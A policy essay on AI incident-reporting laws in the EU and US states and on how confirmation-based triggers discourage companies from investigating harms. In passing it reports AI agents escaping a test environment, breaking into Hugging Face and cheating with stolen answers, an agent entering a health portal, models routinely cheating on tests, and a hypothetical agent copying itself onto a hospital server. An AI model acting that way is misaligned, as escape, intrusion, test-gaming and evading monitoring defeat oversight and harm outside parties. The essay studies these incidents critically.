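# The incentive not to confirm that an AI system caused harm

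## How a duty to report can discourage investigation

Incident reporting means telling a public authority or another outside body about an event in which a product or activity caused harm or nearly did. Airlines, nuclear plants, drug makers and hospitals have long had to report incidents. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now written similar duties for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI).

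Many safety laws require a company to report a harm only once it has linked the harm to its product. This can discourage the company from investigating, because it must report if it finds its product at fault but can avoid that duty by leaving the cause undetermined.

### Why governments require reports

Tests before release catch only some failures. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that many risks of advanced AI models depend on context and may become apparent only after people start using them. They therefore want developers and users to submit reports after release.

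When an AI system may have caused harm, two organisations hold most of the records. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, keeps logs of what the system received and did. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, knows what happened to its customers or patients. The person harmed usually has neither set of records, and a government gets them only if someone hands them over. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) base the case for mandatory reports on this gap. They argue that companies understand the technology and its risks far better than governments do, and may not want to disclose serious failures.

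*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observed that AI developers have, by default, an incentive to publicise good results and keep quiet about incidents. Relying on their goodwill may also be unreliable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

Governments also want reports to serve two purposes. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) call these safety learning, which means that others can avoid the same failure, and accountability, which means that someone answers for it. Few reporting systems achieve both, because the prospect of a fine deters the people whose information would be most useful. Accountability can still have benefits. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that identity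 theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% when states made companies report cybersecurity incidents to the attorney general. Firms may have responded by giving up unsafe practices.

Missing reports also distort incident statistics. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the number of recorded incidents depends on how often AI causes harm, how widely people use it and how willing they are to report. Analysts can then mistake a lack of reports for a lack of harm, so an unreported failure makes the product look safer.

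Companies also do not detect every incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Both the provider and the deployer may miss harm that is spread thinly over many people.

### The four parts of a reporting duty

The condition in a law that starts a duty to report is the reporting trigger. Together with its deadline, it has four parts.

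- The event is the kind of occurrence the law covers, such as a death, an injury or a power cut.
- The link is the connection the law requires between product and event. Legislators can demand that the product caused the event, that it contributed, or only that it was running at the time.
- The knowledge requirement fixes what the company must know or believe before it owes a report. Proof may be necessary, or a suspicion may be enough. Some laws also treat a company as knowing what its own files contained or what it should have looked for, which is imputed knowledge.
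- The reporting clock is the time the company has, counted from a stated starting point.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. A deadline fifteen days after an injury is a fixed date, but if the fifteen days start only when the company concludes what caused the injury, the report may not be due until the following year, or may never be due.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides a reporting duty differently, into the body that receives the report, the trigger, the timeframe and the consequence of failing to report. This division is suited to surveying whether countries have a working duty at all, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none of their own. However, "trigger" combines the event, the link and the knowledge requirement, and most of the incentive not to investigate comes from the last two.

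### Four kinds of trigger

Suppose several guests fall ill after a dinner at a restaurant, and the law may oblige the owner to phone the health office.

Under a confirmation trigger, the owner has to phone only after establishing that the restaurant's food caused the illness. A laboratory result from the leftover chicken would establish this, so an owner who throws the chicken away on the night of the dinner may never have to phone.

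A duty triggered by suspicion requires a report as soon as a causal link is reasonably possible or likely. If three guests fell ill after eating the chicken, that would probably be enough, even without a laboratory test.

An event trigger depends on observable facts, whatever their cause. For example, a rule might require the owner to phone in a report whenever three guests from one sitting fall ill within two days, even if they all caught a virus on the bus.

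Under an allegation trigger, someone's claim is enough to create a duty to report. If one guest writes that the chicken made her ill, the owner must pass the complaint on, even if he thinks she is wrong.

### A hospital's missing appointments

The following case is invented, but hospitals already use AI agents for billing and scheduling, according to KFF's *What Should Health Care Do About AI’s Lack of Guardrails?* (2026). These agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) covers one company's agents for booking visits.

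Suppose a provider has sold a hospital an agent that books, moves and cancels appointments. On Monday morning a clerk finds that forty follow-up visits are missing from the calendar. One was a dose check for a man on a blood thinner. Nobody called him in, and over the weekend he came to the emergency department with internal bleeding. The agent may have misread an instruction to clear duplicates and cancelled the visits. But a clerk could have deleted them by mistake, or an update from the separate firm that makes the calendar software could have erased them. The provider has the agent's logs, while the hospital has the calendar's edit history and the patient's chart.

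Under the confirmation trigger, the law requires a report within fifteen days after the provider has established that its system caused serious harm to someone's health. On Monday afternoon, an engineer at the provider sees in the logs that the agent sent a batch of cancellations on the night in question, but the entries do not identify the visits. With the hospital's edit history and two or three days of work, she could rerun the task on a copy of the calendar and see whether the same visits disappear.

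On Tuesday she proposes the test, and the company's lawyer asks what it is for. A clean result would not change the company's reporting duty. A bad result would oblige it to report to a regulator that can fine it, and would put a damaging document in its files. On Wednesday the engineers change the agent so that it asks a human before cancelling more than five visits. This is a sensible repair, and they can make it without finding out what happened to the forty. On Thursday someone closes the ticket as "cause undetermined, possible synchronisation error". On Friday the company owes no report, because the reporting period has not begun. Nobody has lied, but other hospitals that use the agent have heard nothing.

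With only the trigger changed, the law requires a report within fifteen days of the provider learning that a patient was seriously harmed after an appointment disappeared from a calendar its agent could edit. The fifteen days start on Tuesday, when the hospital's risk manager phones the provider about the bleeding. The lawyer's question now has a different answer, because the report is due whatever the test shows, and a finding that the calendar firm's update deleted the visits would help the provider. The engineer gets her two or three days. On Friday the company sends a short notice with the dates, the agent's version and a statement that it is still investigating the cause. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar order in the European Commission's draft reporting template, where an early report gives the likely cause and the definitive cause can wait for the final report.

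Under a suspicion trigger, the time limit for reporting would probably have started on Monday afternoon, when the engineer saw the batch of cancellations. The company would still be tempted, though less strongly, not to open the logs. Under an allegation trigger, the time limit would start when the patient's family wrote to blame the agent.

The event trigger has weaknesses too. If a clerk deleted the visits, the provider still has to file a report about a harm it had no part in, and an official has to read it. The provider also can't report the bleeding unless it hears about it. The agent's logs cover only the calendar, and Health Data Management notes that health care organisations using booking agents still have to track what happens afterwards. A provider that never asks its customers how their patients fared may never learn of a reportable event.

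The event trigger also doesn't remove the fear of a lawsuit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, describes companies and insurers that turn to lawyers before safety engineers and bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The evidence comes from cyber insurance, and the extension to AI is a plausible prediction. Companies could therefore resist the engineer's test under either law, but the confirmation trigger gives them a second reason to do so.

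Arnold and Llerena identify the same problem in a related kind of rule. If a company must report only what a risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company benefits from doing a poor one or none. In their view, reporting should bring out the facts about an incident, so the law should not require those facts before a company reports.

Evidence from data breach laws suggests that the wording of a duty to report affects what companies disclose. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting breaches. According to Wei and Heim, Kesari found that companies then did not report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The companies were using an exemption, though, which is different from refusing to investigate.

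### Ignorance, deferral, uncertainty and concealment

"Cause undetermined" on the hospital's ticket could describe several different weeks at the provider.

A company practices strategic ignorance when it chooses not to run a test it could run, because the result might create a duty to report. It can also avoid the duty through deferral, which looks more like investigating. It might approve the test, schedule it for next month, ask a hospital for more records and then wait for an outside expert, so that the inquiry stays open and the duty never starts.

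A third company might rerun the task fifty times, see the visits disappear in three runs, and find that the hospital's edit history no longer covers the night in question. Its engineers have investigated thoroughly and still cannot tell whether their system caused the harm. Such genuine uncertainty may be common with AI agents because, according to Sidhu and colleagues, their memory systems may not keep enough information for investigators to trace what happened.

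Concealment differs from all of these because the company already has the answer. The engineer reruns the task, the same forty visits vanish, and she writes it up, but the company tells the regulator that the cause is unknown. That company has broken the law by withholding what it found, even if the duty to report begins only at confirmation. The company that declined the test may have broken no law, unless the law imputes knowledge to it or separately requires it to investigate. A heavier fine for concealment would not apply to that company and might give it more reason not to find out.

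Outsiders can rarely tell these cases apart without internal records, and sometimes not even with them. In June 2026 an unreleased agent from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that the company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and that it later conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information"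 (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

OpenAI found the breach by going back through its own records and then disclosed it, which does not fit strategic ignorance. The four weeks between the record and the email are harder to interpret. A company might wait for a complete account to be thorough or to put off bad news, and an outsider can't tell which from the dates alone.

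It is unclear how strong the incentive not to confirm a harm is for AI companies, and which rules would weaken it without serious drawbacks. The hospital's provider has other reasons to find the cause, starting with the need to get the next forty appointments right, and these may outweigh its wish to avoid a report. Wider reporting triggers can also cause problems. Wei and Heim warn that if the threshold is too low, reports that may not be useful can overwhelm the people who have to read them.

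## What AI reporting laws require before a report is due

None of the main AI reporting laws requires a company to prove that its system caused a harm before it must report. In the European Union, a reasonably likely link is enough, or a suspected one if someone has died. But the laws define the reportable event as a harm that the AI system led to, so a company that has not looked for the cause can argue that it does not yet know of any reportable event.

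The reporting duties are recent. Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. The American state laws came later.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places many of its duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education, policing or deciding who gets essential services. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and toys. Article 73 requires these providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred.

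A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73*, as amended to July 2026, sets the time limits. For most serious incidents, the provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". In any event, it must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident.

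After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause, and no later than 10 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The provision that sets the two-day limit does not mention a causal finding.

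On a plain reading, a causal finding can only make the report due sooner. A provider that avoids the finding gains at most 15 days, because the outer limit runs from when the provider becomes "aware of the serious incident". How well this limit works depends on what that phrase means.

### Two readings of "becomes aware"

A harm meets the definition of a serious incident only if the AI system led to it. A provider could therefore argue that it cannot be aware of a serious incident until it knows that its system led to the harm. The provider in the hospital example would know that a patient had bled and that forty appointments had disappeared, but it would deny knowing of a serious incident. On this reading, the 15-day period also starts only after a causal finding, so a provider would not have to report if it never looked for the cause.

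At least one law firm describes the rule similarly. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadlines start once a provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link or sees a reasonable likelihood of one. However, this is a short summary for clients and contains no argument against the alternative.

The wording of Article 73 better supports the other reading, in which the 15 days start when the provider learns of the harmful event. A provider that has established a likely link must already report immediately. If the 15 days started at the same moment, they would only cap how long "immediately" can last. The words "in any event" suggest a limit that applies whether or not the provider has established that link.

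Two other paragraphs support the same reading. One lets a provider send an incomplete report first and complete it later, and the other starts the provider's duty to investigate after it has reported. Neither would make much sense if the provider had to know the cause before the time limit started. The two-day limit for emergencies would also be of little use then, because engineers may need weeks to work out why a power grid failed.

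The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, partly supports this second reading. The draft counts the deadlines from the provider's awareness and does not add a causal finding as a condition. It also states that a provider should submit an initial report if, after two days, it does not know whether a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible. Irreversibility is part of the definition of a serious incident, just as causation is, so a provider that is unsure about causation should arguably report too. However, the Commission does not draw that conclusion, and the draft does not define "becomes aware".

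The draft also describes a reportable incident as one that is causal, "or likely to be causal", for the harm. This suggests a compromise in which the 15-day outer limit starts when the provider knows of the harm and knows facts that make a link to its system reasonably likely, so suspicion would be enough to start it. This reading probably fits the definition and the deadlines best, but it still gives a provider a reason not to open its logs. Neither Article 73 nor the draft settles whether a provider counts as knowing what its logs contain.

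In the hospital case, Article 73 might not cover the agent, because booking appointments is not obviously a high-risk use. If it does, the start of the 15 days depends on what the law treats as the trigger. If the trigger is the harmful event, they start on Tuesday, when the risk manager phones about the bleeding. They probably start on Tuesday under the compromise too, because the engineer had seen the batch of cancellations the day before. If she had not opened the logs, the provider could dispute that date. If the law requires a causal finding, closing the ticket as "cause undetermined" means the 15 days never start.

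The deadline in Article 73 runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Read literally, this could start the provider's deadline when the hospital learns of the harm, even if nobody has told the provider. The Commission's draft avoids that result by mentioning only the provider's awareness. Under the draft, a deployer that has identified a serious incident should tell the provider within 24 hours, and should take over the provider's duties if the provider does not answer within another 24.

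### How strong the causal link must be

The Commission's draft uses a "but-for" test, under which an AI system's failure is a cause if, without it, the harm would not have occurred in the form it did. The draft relaxes this test in brackets, so that it is enough if the harm would probably not have occurred without the failure.

The brackets contain two standards: that the harm was "reasonably likely" not to have occurred, and that this was "more probable". If the provider's engineer put the chance that the agent deleted the appointments at 30%, she might well call that reasonably likely, but it would not be more probable than not. A provider that wants to avoid a report has an obvious reason to prefer the second standard, and to stop investigating while its estimate is still below 50%.

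The draft covers indirect causes more broadly. In one example, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a doctor relies on the analysis, and the patient is harmed. In another, a hiring system rejects qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining applicants. The provider must report in both cases, even though a person made the final decision.

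However, the draft excludes incidents that are due to unexpected use or errors by the system's users. The provider can therefore also leave open whether this exclusion applies. In the hospital case, it could accept that its agent cancelled the visits but suggest that a clerk had given the agent an instruction nobody could have foreseen. The hospital's records might be the only way to check whether that is true.

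Article 73 also leaves many injuries to other laws. If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The EU's medical device rules cover deaths and injuries. The system in the Commission's example of the misread scan would usually be a medical device, so the harm to the patient would usually not require an Article 73 report. AI in cars and aircraft falls outside Article 73 entirely.

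The draft guidance may still change. The AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) is dated 26 September 2025 and only opened a consultation. The Commission had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed progress in summer 2026, and it appears not to have done so since.

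### When Article 73 starts to apply

The high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed most of them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which cover how to classify high-risk systems and what their providers must do. Whether it also postpones Article 73 is disputed. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus does not mention in its list of new dates, so the general start date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply.

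Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* adopts this literal reading for AI in regulated products and describes the duty as having moved to an earlier date. The original AI Act had postponed the classification rule for products "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, and those obligations would have included incident reporting. The Omnibus replaced that phrase with the narrower list.

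Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, takes the opposite view. According to its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, the duty to report serious incidents starts in December 2027 and August 2028, together with the other high-risk rules. The draft gives no reasons, but a good one is that the provisions that make a system high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Until they apply, it is hard to see which systems Article 73 could cover.

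The amended Article 111 makes the disagreement less important. Under it, the AI Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III rules start only if their design changes significantly after that date. A system on sale today would therefore not come under Article 73 before December 2027, even if the article is formally in force. It could stay exempt for longer if its provider does not significantly change its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So although Article 73 is the most detailed AI reporting rule in Europe, it probably produces few or no reports for now.

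### General-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required these providers to track and document serious incidents and report relevant information "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026.

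Article 55 sets no fixed number of days for reporting and contains no causal test. It also relies on the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers only AI systems, while Article 55 concerns models. A model is the trained component, and a system is a product built around it. The Commission acknowledges this mismatch in its draft guidance on Article 73.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the missing detail. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its deadlines for an initial report depend on the harm:

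- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training)
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident. This avoids much of the argument over Article 73, because a company can usually tell that its model was involved well before it can tell whether the model caused the harm. In the hospital case, the logs would show on Monday that the model had sent cancellations that night.

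Reporting under the Code still depends on the company hearing about the incident. The provider of a model often sells it to another company, which builds a product and sells that to a hospital or a bank. News of an injury may have to pass through both organizations before it reaches the provider. A company that has not signed the Code can also dispute whether the Code's deadlines have any bearing on what "without undue delay" means.

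An early test of the duty came in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required OpenAI to report this, and note that it did inform the AI Office. They also warn that the Act may not cover future incidents of this kind. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. This request suggests that the Commission did not yet have a full count.

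### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require these companies to report a "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena point out that the three laws define the term identically. There are four categories:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
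- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to evade the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The first three categories require actual harm and a causal connection to it. Unlike Article 73, the definition does not say that a likely connection is enough. The American laws come closest here to requiring confirmation before a report is due.

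Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment and copies itself onto a hospital's server. The server crashes, and a patient whose treatment is delayed dies. The developer learns of the escape on Monday, but an escape that has hurt nobody is not in the third category. On Wednesday it learns of the death. The developer's engineers would need access to the hospital's server to find out whether the agent crashed it. Until they have examined the server, the developer can argue that it knows about the escape and the death but does not know that one caused the other.

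California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. No separate deadline runs from the injury itself. If discovering an incident means discovering that it fits the definition, the 15 days do not start until the developer has concluded that the escape caused the death. A court could instead decide that a developer has discovered the incident once it knows of the escape and the death.

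New York gives AI developers 72 hours to report an incident. Under the bill its legislature passed in June 2025, the 72 hours began when the developer learned of an incident, or learned facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, her office described the limit as 72 hours from determining that an incident had occurred. A developer can put off that determination, but it has much less control over when it learns the facts.

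### Conditions that only an investigation can settle

The fourth category, deception, requires no harm, so a developer cannot avoid it by not confirming what caused an injury. But Arnold and Llerena argue that it has a similar problem, and they use the Hugging Face break-in as an example. Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, so they think only the deception category could apply. The public facts do not clearly satisfy all three of its conditions.

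For a report to be due, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. They may also have just been using every means available to solve the task. The public accounts do not show whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing.

The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were in an evaluation, but it was meant to measure their hacking skills in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met, because nobody appears to have designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.

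They consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Greater hacking skill increases the harm an agent could do, but so do most improvements in AI models. An incident that injured nobody is also far less severe than one that kills more than 50 people.

Arnold and Llerena object to requiring the facts before the report because a company would have to investigate before it could answer most of these questions. They would require a report for deception or loss of control without further conditions, and for the theft of a model even if nobody has been hurt. They argue that legislators can require reports in more cases because each report consists of little more than a date and a short summary.

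Their argument extends the problem beyond causation. A developer that never checks whether its agents hid their actions avoids the deception category, just as the hospital's provider avoids a causal finding. If the law makes a report due only once a fact is established, and only the company can establish that fact, the company has a reason not to do so.

The case is less conclusive as evidence of how companies behave, because OpenAI published a summary of the break-in even though it may have had no duty to do so under the state laws. If wider triggers made every deception reportable, developers might also have to report hundreds of ordinary test results. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The condition about catastrophic risk excludes such results, but it also lets the developer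 decide what is serious.

The table sets out the four parts of each reporting duty.

| Law | Event | Link | Knowledge | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: most serious incidents | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | The AI system led to the harm, directly or indirectly | An established link or its reasonable likelihood; failing that, awareness of the incident | Immediately after the finding, and within 15 days of awareness |
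| Article 73: deaths | A death | The same | Suspicion of a link; failing that, awareness of the incident | As soon as the provider suspects a link, and within 10 days of awareness |
| Article 73: gravest cases | Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | The same | Awareness of the incident | Immediately, and within 2 days of awareness |
| Article 55 and the Code of Practice | The harms in Article 73, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The model's involvement led to the harm | Reasonable suspicion of a link | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from learning that the model was involved |
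| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315: three harm categories | Death, bodily injury or catastrophic damage | The harm resulted from tampering with or theft of the weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk | Discovery of the incident, in California | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; 72 hours in New York |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315: deception category | A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring | No harm needed, but the incident must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | The same | The same |

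## When not knowing pays

Under a confirmation trigger, a company gains by not investigating if reporting a confirmed link would hurt it more than knowing about the link would help it. A simple model of the provider in the hospital example shows how large each loss and benefit must be for the provider to be better off not investigating.

### The choice in numbers

The provider does not know whether its agent caused the harm. Its decision depends on six quantities:

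- p, the chance that the system caused the harm
- c, the cost of investigating
- R, the cost of reporting a confirmed link, including any fines, lawsuits and lost customers that follow
- B, the private value of knowing that the system was at fault, which is mainly a better repair
- q, the chance that outsiders prove the link anyway
- F, the penalty if they do

The model assumes that an investigation always finds the answer, that the company reports any link it finds, and that a company that reports does not also pay F.

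A company that does not investigate has an expected cost of pqF. One that investigates pays c and, with chance p, also pays R and gains B. Investigating is therefore the cheaper choice only if

p(B + qF − R) > c

Suppose p = 0.3 and q = 0.1 and, in millions of dollars, c = 0.2, R = 5, B = 1 and F = 15. The left side is then 0.3 × (1 + 0.1 × 15 − 5) = −0.75. This is less than c, so the company does not investigate.

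Because the left side is negative, the company would refuse even a free investigation. It becomes more reluctant as it grows surer that its system was at fault, because it has more to lose by investigating. If p rises to 0.9, the left side falls to −2.25.

The company would investigate if q rose above about 0.31. If q stayed at 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed about $47 million, roughly three times its original level. A government could also lower R, for example by legally protecting companies that report, but R would have to fall below about $1.8 million.

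Under an event trigger, the company must file a report regardless of what it finds. R drops out of the comparison because the company incurs it either way, and F drops out because the company has reported. The company therefore investigates if pB > c. Here pB is 0.3 and c is 0.2, so it investigates.

This result assumes that a report admitting fault costs no more than a report that leaves the cause open. If the admission adds a cost A, perhaps because it helps people sue, the condition becomes p(B − A) > c. With these numbers, the company investigates only if A is below about $0.33 million, so even a fairly small expected cost from lawsuits could deter it from investigating.

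### Clearing the system's name, or waiting

An investigation can also show that the system was not at fault. If that result is worth V to the company, it adds (1 − p)V to the left side. Under the confirmation trigger, V would have to exceed about $1.36 million to change the decision. A provider might well value a clean result that highly if the hospital was about to cancel a large contract.

V is probably larger under an event trigger, because an official report already connects the product with a harm and the company wants to correct that impression. If nobody outside the company suspects its system, the company has no such impression to correct.

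The company can also start an inquiry and not finish it. Suppose a court or regulator treats a company with an open inquiry more leniently than one that never started one, reducing the penalty from $15 million to $10 million. Keeping the inquiry open costs $50,000.

| Choice under the confirmation trigger | Calculation | Expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate, and report any link | 0.2 + 0.3 × (5 − 1) | 1.40 |
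| Refuse to investigate | 0.3 × 0.1 × 15 | 0.45 |
| Keep the inquiry open | 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 | 0.35 |

Here the company does better to delay than to refuse, as long as keeping the inquiry open costs less than $0.15 million, the expected saving on the penalty. Delay also lets the company finish its inquiry quickly and pay R instead of F if a journalist or regulator comes close to the answer.

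These figures are invented, and real ones could reverse the result. The model is more useful for showing which quantities matter and whether a proposed rule changes any of them.

### Why silence does not give the company away

Outsiders could defeat this strategy by assuming the worst of any company that stays silent, and economists have shown that under certain conditions they should. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box of apples, which buyers know the seller has counted. If the seller mentions no number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". For the same reason, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the true number, even if it is low.

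Paul Milgrom published a similar result in the same year. In the process economists call "unraveling," the best sellers disclose first, then the next best disclose to avoid being mistaken for the rest, until only the worst are silent. If unraveling worked for AI incidents, the hospital would read "cause undetermined" as an admission that the agent had deleted the appointments.

But Grossman assumes that buyers know the seller has the information, and that the seller can disclose it truthfully at no cost. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, show how the argument fails without the first assumption. A doctoral student looking for a job can hide a rejection from a journal, because employers who hear nothing can't tell whether the journal rejected her paper, is still reviewing it or never received it.

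A firm that hides a bad test result is better protected when more firms have not tested. Suppose that products cause between 0 and 10 units of harm, with every level equally likely and an average of 5. If buyers know that all firms have tested their products, they should assume that a silent firm's product causes 10 units. If half of the firms have not tested, and buyers cannot tell which, a silent firm's product causes about 5.9 units on average. A firm whose test shows 9 units can then say nothing and let buyers assume 5.9. If only one firm in ten has not tested, buyers should assume about 7.6.

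Honest failures to find a cause therefore protect an AI provider that avoids looking, since outsiders can rarely tell the two apart.

Dranove and Jin (2010) report in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* that unraveling often fails in ordinary markets too. Restaurants, for instance, have usually not shown customers their hygiene reports until regulators required it.

### Disclosure duties can reduce testing

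Requiring a firm to disclose what it knows can make it less willing to find out. This is a drawback of compulsory disclosure, which is the obvious remedy if silence does not work as a signal.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, examine this problem for a seller who can test a product at no cost. Without a duty to disclose, buyers do not believe a silent seller who claims not to know the quality, since the test is free, so the seller tests and discloses. With a duty to disclose every result, buyers can believe that claim from a law-abiding seller, who would have had to disclose any result. They then assume average quality, and a seller content with the average price can skip the test.

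*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) adds a cost of testing. In its model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. Buyers cannot see whether a firm has tested, though the government sometimes can. The model first assumes that firms are not liable for the harm.

Fewer firms test their products when they must disclose the results. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one, while a firm that does not test loses sales because buyers suspect it is hiding something. If disclosure is mandatory, testing is less valuable to the firm because it cannot hide bad results and buyers treat an untested product as average. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

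Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because firms test more when disclosure is voluntary but can hide alarming results. The two rules are equivalent under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm even if it was careful. Buyers then expect full compensation and do not need to know the risk. That result assumes that victims can show which product hurt them, which is in doubt after many AI incidents.

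More testing is also not always worthwhile. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that only reveals something early from information that makes a product more valuable. In his model, voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation, and sellers should have to disclose. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that if owners know more than buyers before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. An AI provider usually knows more than its customers, even before it opens the logs.

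All of these models concern sales, not reports to a regulator after an accident. Knowing an incident's cause can help other users avoid the same harm, so the information probably has the kind of value that Shavell thinks worth paying for. But in both settings, a duty triggered by knowledge makes acquiring that knowledge less attractive.

Heavier penalties may also work less well than the small model suggests. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models sellers who must pay damages to buyers if they are caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value. Sellers disclose less often as the damages or the chance of being caught rises, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more when the seller is silent. This may not apply to a fine that goes to the government, and Dye's sellers already have the estimate and decide only whether to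 reveal it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that raising F always increases disclosure.

### When an investigation helps the regulator

The small model also leaves out the risk that an investigation, by creating documents and witnesses, makes the regulator more likely to discover a harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, analyse this problem for companies that check their own compliance with pollution rules. They describe how the brewer Coors discovered during an internal review that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines, although the state would never have known about the emissions without the review.

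In the model, a firm has to investigate before it can repair anything. Investigation reveals the whole problem, and a repair removes all the harm. The regulator is more likely to detect an unrepaired harm if the firm has investigated it.

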